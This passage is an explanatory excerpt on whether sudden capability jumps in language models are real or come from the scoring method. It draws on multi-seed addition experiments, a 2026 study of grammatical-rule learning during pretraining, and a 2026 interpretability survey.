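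A curve with one training run per model size can therefore jump because one run landed in the failing group and the next in the successful one. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, which used hundreds of seeds, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, even where the most common result jumped. The jump in each individual model was still real, and no choice of score removed it.

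Evidence from 2026 also suggests that some transitions are real. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tracked how strongly a model preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones during training. For most grammatical rules, the difference in log-likelihood between the two rose over the same stretch of training as accuracy. The overall training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not indicate when the model would learn each rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all, since sharp changes also appear in continuous scores and in models' internal representations. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour come from real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.
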